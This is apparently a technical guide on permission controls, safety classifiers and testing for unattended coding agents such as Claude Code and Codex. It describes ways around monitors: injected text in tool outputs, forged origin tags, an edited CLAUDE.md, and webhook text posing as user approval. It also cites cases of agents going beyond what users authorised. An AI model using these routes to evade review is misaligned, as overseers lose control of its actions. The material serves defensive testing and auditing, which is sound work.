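A sandbox limits what an action can affect but doesn't check whether the action is sensible. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the working directory, and by default Claude can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns those retries off. Files that leave the sandbox need a separate check, such as a colleague's review of a patch.

The sandbox can't replace approval for deployment or external email, because both are meant to affect things outside it. For its own staff, OpenAI combines a mandatory sandbox with a managed list of network destinations and a second model that reviews requests to go beyond those limits.

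### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

A developer can run Claude Code non-interactively with the `-p` option. Since version 2.1.302, these runs have started in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another. Some runs on earlier versions could start in auto mode, so a company reviewing an old job needs to know which version ran it. In Manual mode, Anthropic specifies that Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule or the developer's approval program accepts it. Another mode, dontAsk, always denies calls that would cause a prompt, and Anthropic recommends it for automated build systems.

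Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks normally start in auto mode, where a second model decides which actions to allow. They ignore a dontAsk setting in the user's files without warning. An owner who tested the nightly job on a company server and then moved it to Anthropic's cloud could therefore replace firm refusals with a model's judgment without noticing.

Codex can also run saved tasks, which OpenAI calls automations, on a schedule. As OpenAI described them in May 2026, automations use the user's default sandbox settings and never ask for approval, if administrators allow this. A call that needs network access or has to change files outside the workspace fails unless a rule allows it. If administrators forbid the never-ask policy, the automation uses the approval settings of the user's chosen mode.

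Auto-review, which lets a second model answer Codex's approval requests, usually doesn't apply to these automations. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature works only when Codex can ask for approval, so it has nothing to review under the never-ask policy. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must also turn Auto-review on in the settings before they can choose it.

### How auto mode decides

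In auto mode, Claude Code checks each proposed action in this order:

1. It applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. A match usually settles the matter.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to ordinary files in the working directory.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, the second model.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude learns of the refusal and can try a safer way.

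While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Narrow allow rules still apply, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that even these can let through a harmful argument the user didn't foresee. The classifyAllShell setting instead sends every shell command to the classifier, except those a deny or ask rule catches.

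The classifier has its own rules, written in ordinary language. Hard denials come first, and neither the user nor any exception can lift them. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data outside the company. Soft denials come next and cover actions such as production deployments, but a listed exception or a specific request from the user can lift them. For example, "Deploy build 512 to production" could lift one, while "get the fix out" would probably be too vague.

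A hard denial still depends on a model to identify when the rule applies. A deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings is firmer because ordinary code enforces it before the action reaches the classifier. However, a deny rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same action in another form. The surest way to prevent the model from deploying during the nightly job is to keep the deployment credential out of its session.

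Customising the classifier's rules can also remove protection by accident. If a company writes its own list of soft denials and leaves out the marker that includes the built-in ones, the classifier loses its default rule against production deployments.

#### What the classifier gets to read

The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (except simple lookups), and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the classifier because hostile text usually enters through them. Suppose Claude reads a file containing an instruction to send the company's passwords to a web address. The instruction can't influence the classifier, which never sees the file. If Claude tries to send the passwords, the classifier sees that command and can block it because the user never asked for it. A separate check scans tool outputs and warns Claude about suspicious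 text.

Anthropic also withholds Claude's explanations from the classifier, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including Claude's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The classifier caught the most of these actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

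This protection also deprives the classifier of information about where Claude got a value. If Claude proposes deploying build 512, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the build system or from a customer's email. The harness's origin records and labels have to show the source.

OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, gives its reviewer a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs and Codex's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore check more facts, but hostile text in tool outputs can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands. On artificial test cases, it rejected 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of actions caused by certain prompt injections. The second rate was 90.2% when the tests included attacks that delete or alter data, although Trębacz and colleagues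 considered many of the missed cases minor.

#### What happens after repeated blocks

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, an interactive session resumes asking the user. A cloud task shows a prompt and waits until someone opens the run and answers. A `-p` run has nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses the action and, according to Anthropic, continues the run. Anthropic's earlier engineering article described such runs as ending at that point, so a company that relied on that behaviour now needs its own way to stop them. Claude Code can report each denial to the company's code, which could count the denials and end the process.

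Auto-review interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. When nobody is present, interrupting is the safer default because continued attempts give a misled agent more chances to find an action the reviewer will allow.

### Whose words the classifier takes as the user's

A specific request from the user can lift a soft denial, so it matters which text reaches the classifier as a user message. In a chat, that text is what the user types, but nobody types anything during a nightly run.

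Anthropic doesn't specify in its account of the classifier whether text from a schedule, channel or webhook counts as a user message. A scheduled task's saved prompt can't act as approval, so "deploy if the tests pass" shouldn't lift the denial of a production deployment. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide to scheduled tasks how the classifier receives that prompt, or whether it also receives the untrusted label on text from outside systems.

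If the classifier treats trigger text as the user's words, an outsider who can write part of a webhook might supply the specific request that lifts a soft denial. If it doesn't treat even the saved prompt as the user's words, it has little evidence of what the owner wanted and may block the job's ordinary work, as the version that received only tool calls did.

Anthropic found a similar problem with subagents, which Claude starts to handle part of a task. A subagent receives Claude's instruction as its user message, so within the subagent, anything Claude delegates appears to have the user's authorisation. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's own request.

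Anyone who can change CLAUDE.md in the repository may influence the classifier's decisions, because the classifier reads that file. If a pull request starts a scheduled task, the task may use the contributor's version of the repository, which may include a changed CLAUDE.md. The company should require a colleague to review changes to the file. When the agent runs on an outsider's version of the repository, the company should avoid giving it any permission that only the classifier protects.

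### Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 and published evidence that it works better than asking people for permission. Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do sometimes disagree with it, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

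The more direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They did coding work in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. These counts follow from the totals that Anthropic reported:

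| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

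Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the setting was artificial. The testers weren't protecting their own code or data, so they may have been less careful than a real owner. Anthropic also didn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The study measured people answering one prompt after another during other work, so it doesn't show how well an owner would judge a single, complete request to release build 512.

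Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than this comparison that auto mode itself prevents harm.

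Anthropic got a worse result in an earlier test with an older classifier model, which missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Outside researchers have also found errors in such classifiers. Apollo Research's artificial attacks got past auto mode's classifier 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

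The experiment supports using the classifier instead of a person who has to answer dozens of prompts. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer, so the alternative is often to refuse the action. Refusing every unlisted action would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier let 116 through. The classifier is worth using unattended if the extra work it permits outweighs the harm from the dangerous commands it allows, which depends mainly on whether the company can undo them.

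### The nightly run, action by action

Suppose the maintenance agent's logs are already in its working directory, and the other three actions need shell commands with network access. Nobody has added any rules. The four actions would then have roughly these results:

| Action | Claude Code with `-p` | Claude Code scheduled task | Codex automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
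| Open pull request | Denied | Normally runs if it matches the request | Fails |
| Send outside email | Denied | The classifier decides | Fails |
| Deploy | Denied | Blocked by default | Fails |

None of these defaults matches what the owner granted. The `-p` run can't even edit the code to prepare a fix. The scheduled task might send an email that the owner wanted to read first, and all three prevent a release that the owner authorised under fixed conditions. The owner therefore needs a different arrangement for each action:

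- Read logs: a rule written in advance lets the job read one product's logs, and the run continues without asking anyone.
- Open pull request: as in the stored plan for failed builds, the agent writes the fix in a sandbox and the harness opens the pull request. If the sandbox blocks something the fix needs, the agent records the problem and leaves the fix unfinished.
- Send outside email: the agent saves a draft, and the harness queues it for the owner. The agent has no tool for sending it.
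- Deploy: a fixed release program checks the conditions in the owner's grant and, if they all hold, deploys with no new approval. If any check fails or can't get an answer, the program leaves production alone and queues a request for the owner.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar choices by Anthropic's customers. At the self-driving company Nuro, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests the next morning. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when he works on production systems. These accounts show how some customers divide the work, but Anthropic published them to promote auto mode, so we can't use them to judge how often the arrangement fails.

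A classifier could still help decide whether the maintenance agent may run commands inside the sandbox that no rule covers, such as clearing temporary files or running an unfamiliar test tool. A wrong decision there might spoil the night's patch, but the sandbox has no access to production or the mail system.

One night, build 513 passes its tests but contains an unreviewed change. The release program blocks its deployment, and the rest of the run continues. The next morning, a colleague reviews the change. The harness then repeats the checks and prompts the owner to approve that exact build. The 15-minute limit starts when the owner approves it.

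## Testing and auditing the permissions

The maintenance agent's owner can test whether the release program blocks unreviewed changes, rather than wait for a build like 513 to find out. If a bad release does get through, a good log helps the owner find the check that failed. The test and the log both need evidence from outside the agent, because an agent can be wrong about what it did.

### The test procedure

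1. List every origin that can start the agent or add text to the model's input.
2. List every consequential action, meaning one that changes or reveals something outside the agent.
3. Write down the expected result for each pair before running anything.
4. Set up a copy of the system with test accounts and a production server that no customer uses.
5. Send the same request through each origin.
6. Read the result from the outside system, such as the build that the server is running or the messages that left the mail server.
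7. Compare it with the expected result. If something blocked the action, record what blocked it and why.

The maintenance agent has five origins and four actions, so the test has 5 × 4 = 20 cells. Under the authority table set out earlier, the harness should allow the action outright in six cells, refuse it in five and allow it under a condition in nine. Each conditional cell needs one test that meets the condition and one that doesn't, which makes 6 + 5 + 18 = 29 tests. Eight cells depend on a grant that expires, so each needs another test with an expired grant, for a total of 37. The nightly deployment has several conditions and needs a test for each.

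*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, also recommends testing both that permitted actions succeed and that forbidden ones fail, because a successful permitted action doesn't show what else the same identity can do.

Some origins need more than one row because the same request could reach the model with different text around it. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw's regular half-hourly turns run in the agent's main session, while jobs set for an exact time can run in a separate session without the earlier conversation.

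For the deployment column, the tester could use the sentence "Deploy build 530 to production". The owner types it in the chat, a contributor puts it in a commit message, a customer emails it, and the triage agent sends it as a message. For the nightly job, the tester plants it in the logs. Because the wording stays the same, any difference in the results must come from the sentence's origin or the surrounding material.

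*SEAM* (2026) shows why this matters for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A warning in the user's instruction stopped a harmful action, but the same warning in an email on screen often didn't. In a third version, the user quoted the email's sentence word for word, which separated the effect of the channel from that of the speaker. The maintenance agent's owner can run the same test by pasting the customer's sentence into the chat. The harness should then ask who wants the deployment.

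The tester should also send messages that claim a false origin. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested whether false warnings could make agents abandon a permitted task. Three models stopped in 0%, 27% and 0% of runs with truthful origin tags, and in 0%, 20% and 7% with forged tags inside the text. When the attacker could change the authoritative record, the models stopped in 93% to 100% of runs. Stopping was correct in that case because the record no longer showed an approval. A reviewer therefore has to test forged text and separately check who can write to the record.

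#### Why a blocked action needs a reason

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, defined here as models that review proposed actions. The study paired each of 50 operations with four sets of evidence, two that permitted it and two that didn't. A guardrail that always allows or always blocks therefore gets half of the cases wrong. Each operation that a guardrail allowed ran in a local environment, and separate code read back the account balances, database rows, files or signatures.

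In one run with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, two review formats both blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but one completed 71 of the 80 permitted requests and the other only 10. The second format blocked 58 of the forbidden requests because the software couldn't use the model's answer, and only 22 because the model judged them forbidden. Both formats would have received a perfect score if only blocked attacks had been counted.

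### Checks that ordinary software tests can settle

If the model declines to propose a deployment, the test hasn't reached the harness's own check. The tester can replace the model with a short script that always emits the forbidden call. Mellafe Zuvic did this, as did Dantuluri and Sundi, to test the authorization code separately from the model's behaviour.

*KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a control system for company agents. In one scripted test, a tool response contained a forged approval. The system refused the request, and nothing changed at the target. In another test, 32 simultaneous copies of one call produced a single effect. The tests used a minimal policy written for the purpose, so they are more useful as a pattern to copy than as evidence about a product.

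For the five cells with an outright refusal, one scripted test per rule is usually enough for a given version of the harness, because the same code gives the same answer to the same input. Repeating a test helps only where timing matters, as with simultaneous calls. Testing unusual inputs is more useful than repeating tests, since ScopeGate's bug with "not a number" appeared only when someone tried that value.

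*Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that applies the same check to unattended programs, engineers and users who start a run from chat. It always returns error 403 when a caller requests a tool it may not use, so a test can check for that code. But the gateway grants access based on the caller's identity, so it would treat the nightly job and the owner's chat alike if both used the owner's identity. The maintenance agent's harness therefore also has to check the origin label.

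The cell for pull requests that start from the support mailbox needs two kinds of test. A script can confirm that the build has no secrets, but model behaviour can only be sampled, so estimating how often a customer's email leads the model to write a harmful patch requires repeated runs.

### How many clean runs support a claimed failure rate

Suppose the model fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

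(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty clean runs therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 5%. If those runs are spread evenly over all 20 cells, each cell gets only three, and the upper bound for each cell is 63%. Testing every cell 60 times would take 1,200 runs, which is a good reason to enforce limits in code wherever possible and sample only what remains.

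One failure in 60 runs raises the bound to about 8%. If the team then changes the prompt to fix the failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

#### Why repeats of one scenario count for less

Suppose 10% of the emails that attackers might write always mislead the model and the other 90% never do. A tester who picks one email at random and sends it 60 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, while a tester who picks 60 different emails at random has about a 0.2% chance.

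Most real cases fall between these extremes. If a tester runs each scenario m times, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, a standard approximation for the number of independent runs is

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 12 emails sent five times each and ρ = 0.5, the 60 runs count as 60 / 3 = 20 independent runs, and the bound is about 15%. If ρ is unknown, the cautious choice is to count each email once, which gives a bound of about 22%. To account for this correlation, Jing and colleagues keep all the results for one operation together in their statistical comparison, since those results share an action and a policy.

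In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate refused 29 calls from an attacking model. This doesn't establish an upper bound of about 10% on the attacker's success rate, because the attacker saw the reasons for earlier refusals and so the runs weren't independent. ScopeGate is also ordinary code, so the number of calls indicates how many different inputs it faced. Any such bound would cover only attacks like those in the sample, and he limits his claim to the attacks and effort in his tests.

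### What the log has to record

For every consequential action, the harness needs an entry with at least these fields:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Origin | The channel and event number, plus the other inputs the model had read |
| Sender | The authenticated account or system, and how the harness verified it |
| Standing instruction | Its version, who saved it and when it expires |
| Credential | The token's ID, whom it names and what it permits |
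| Approval record | Its ID, or the grant that replaced it with the evidence for each condition |
| Call arguments | The exact values sent to the tool |
| Observed effect | The state of the outside system when the harness read it afterwards |

Surapani and colleagues would also log the policy decision and the rule that produced it, so a reviewer can tell a correct refusal from an error. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) gives each intended effect an identifier that stays the same across retries, so one deployment that took two attempts doesn't look like two deployments. UT Austin's slides add the predicted effect and a way to undo it.

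A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, found that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

The agent shouldn't be able to change its own log. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw's code in March 2026 kept its logs in an ordinary directory whose files could be altered. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that the log files of such agents lack access control, integrity protection and the removal of sensitive text. The maintenance agent's harness can send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but not edits. If every entry also includes a digest of the one before, a changed entry will no longer match the digest stored in the next.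 Because a complete log is worth stealing, the harness should remove passwords and customers' personal details before it writes each entry.

### Finding the failed check in a wrongful deployment

Suppose customers lose access to the product one morning, and the owner finds that the nightly job released build 530 with a change nobody had agreed to. The log contains this entry:

```
operation:    op-7731, first attempt
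time:         20 October 2026, 02:14 UTC
origin:       nightly job, event 5518
model inputs: none; the release program chose the build
sender:       scheduler, by its internal credential
instruction:  version 3, saved 2 September 2026 by user ID 1042
              expires 1 December 2026
credential:   token 9c41, for user ID 1042 and the maintenance agent
              permits: deploy main product from the main branch
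approval:     none; grant 88 applies if its conditions hold
  tests:      passed, run 6207, commit 9be2
  review:     approved, pull request 344, commit 41d0
call:         deploy(main product, production, build 530, digest a91c)
built from:   main branch, commit 9be2
decision:     allow, rule "nightly release"
effect:       production runs build 530, digest a91c, read at 02:16 UTC
```

The owner can work through the entry one check at a time:

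- Origin and sender: the scheduler started the job with its own credential, so nobody disguised an email or webhook as the nightly job.
- Standing instruction: the owner saved version 3, and it hadn't expired.
- Credential: the token permitted this product and branch and nothing else.
- Call and effect: production runs the package that the call named, so the deployment service did what the release program requested.
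- Tests: the test run covered commit 9be2, the code in build 530.
- Review: the colleague approved commit 41d0, but the release program deployed 9be2.

The review check failed because a contributor had added a commit after the colleague approved the pull request, and the release program checked only that the pull request had an approval. This was a confused-deputy failure without prompt injection, since the contributor had no right to get unreviewed code deployed but did so through the owner's grant.

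If the log had stored "reviewed: yes", the owner would have found nothing wrong, so the entry has to identify exactly what each piece of evidence covers. To fix the program, the owner makes it compare the two commits, then adds a test for the nightly deployment in which someone changes a pull request after its review.

### What existing benchmarks test

AgentDojo (2024) checks results in much the same way as the procedure above. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), testers plant text at marked places in emails, files and other material that the agent's tools return. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated environment to see whether, for example, the agent moved any money. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and measures how often each succeeds. But the user's task always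 comes from a legitimate user, and the attack always comes from something the agent reads. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent would safely handle a request from a user with too few permissions, a forged webhook or an old scheduled job.

AgentDojo also has faults within that scope. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases where the planted text replaced information the task needed, such as the contents of a bill the user wanted to pay, so an agent that resisted the attack still couldn't complete the task.

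*AgentDyn* (2026) makes the tasks more realistic by requiring the agent to change its plan as it works and to follow some instructions it finds along the way. Its 60 tasks cover GitHub, shopping and daily life, and give 560 attack cases. *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that generates attacks, can run on both these tasks and AgentDojo's. Both benchmarks still test injected content, so neither varies who sends the original request.

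Other benchmarks vary the origin or the sender's authority:

- IHEval puts conflicting instructions in system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool results. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that it supplies the tool calls in advance, so the model doesn't choose actions in a working environment.
- The benchmark in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives instructions many levels of privilege, but marks them with tags inside a single chat message.
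- MUSES-Bench, which *Org-Agent* (2026) describes, has 304 scenarios in which up to 20 users with different authority give an agent instructions. Another 216 vary who may see a protected resource.
- *μ-Bench* (2026) has several people share one voice agent. One may authorise looking up a reservation, another may authorise splitting the bill, and a child may authorise neither.
- *WeClawArena* (2026) has agents with different owners work together. In its software tasks, the code owner's agent must reject approvals that are out of date or come from the wrong owner.
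- *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) changes the name that a subagent displays while its real connection and permissions stay the same.

Jing and colleagues' benchmark varies the evidence of permission most carefully, but it gives the guardrail a ready-made action, so it doesn't test what an agent would choose to do. *FORTIS* (2026) varies how much power a tool has, but not the sender's authority.

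These tests include scheduled jobs less often. Niu and colleagues explain that most earlier benchmarks use agent software written for the experiment, which lacks the background scheduler of a real product. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, runs 406 attacks on actual agent platforms and checks nine output channels for marked credentials. It groups the attacks by the part of the system they exploit, not by who made the request.

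Surapani and colleagues also note that no standard benchmark scores a defence by how much authority an attacker could reach. An attack that causes a misleading summary can count the same as one that causes a deployment. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends that future benchmarks specify the requester, approver, recipient and purpose, and inspect the arguments and the service's responses.

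None of these benchmarks appears to send the same request through a chat, a timer, a webhook, a mailbox and another agent in turn. A company can use published scores to choose a model that resists planted text, but it has to build the 20-cell test itself.

### When to test again

| Change | Why old results may no longer hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New connector | It can add an action, a source of outsiders' text, or both | The new cells, and every existing origin that can now use the connector |
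| New trigger | It can start the agent in a new way | A full new row, plus a test of who can create or edit the trigger |
| Changed default mode | Calls that used to wait or fail may now run | Every unattended row, started exactly as the real job starts |
| New model | It may respond differently to the same text | All sampled tests from zero, and the scripted tests if the format of tool calls has changed |

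If the company gives the maintenance agent a chat connector that can receive and post messages, the test grows from 20 cells (5 × 4) to 30 (6 × 5). One of the ten new cells tests whether a customer's email can cause the agent to post a message.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also lists changes to roles, token scopes, delegation paths and tool endpoints. A supplier can make some of these changes without telling the company, so the owner should also run the scripted tests on a fixed schedule. These tests cost little because they don't need a model.

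Results for one model don't carry over to another, even with the same protections. In SafeClawArena, attacks against GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time on standard OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, a version with extra defences and fewer features. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded near 22% of the time on every platform, so SeClaw made almost no difference.

The total score can hide new failures after a change. Jing and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second reviewing model after a strong first one, using 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules. The second model removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests. In five of six runs of another experiment, changing the output format let some permitted requests through but blocked others that had worked before. The owner should therefore keep the result of every cell and compare it with the result from before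 the change.
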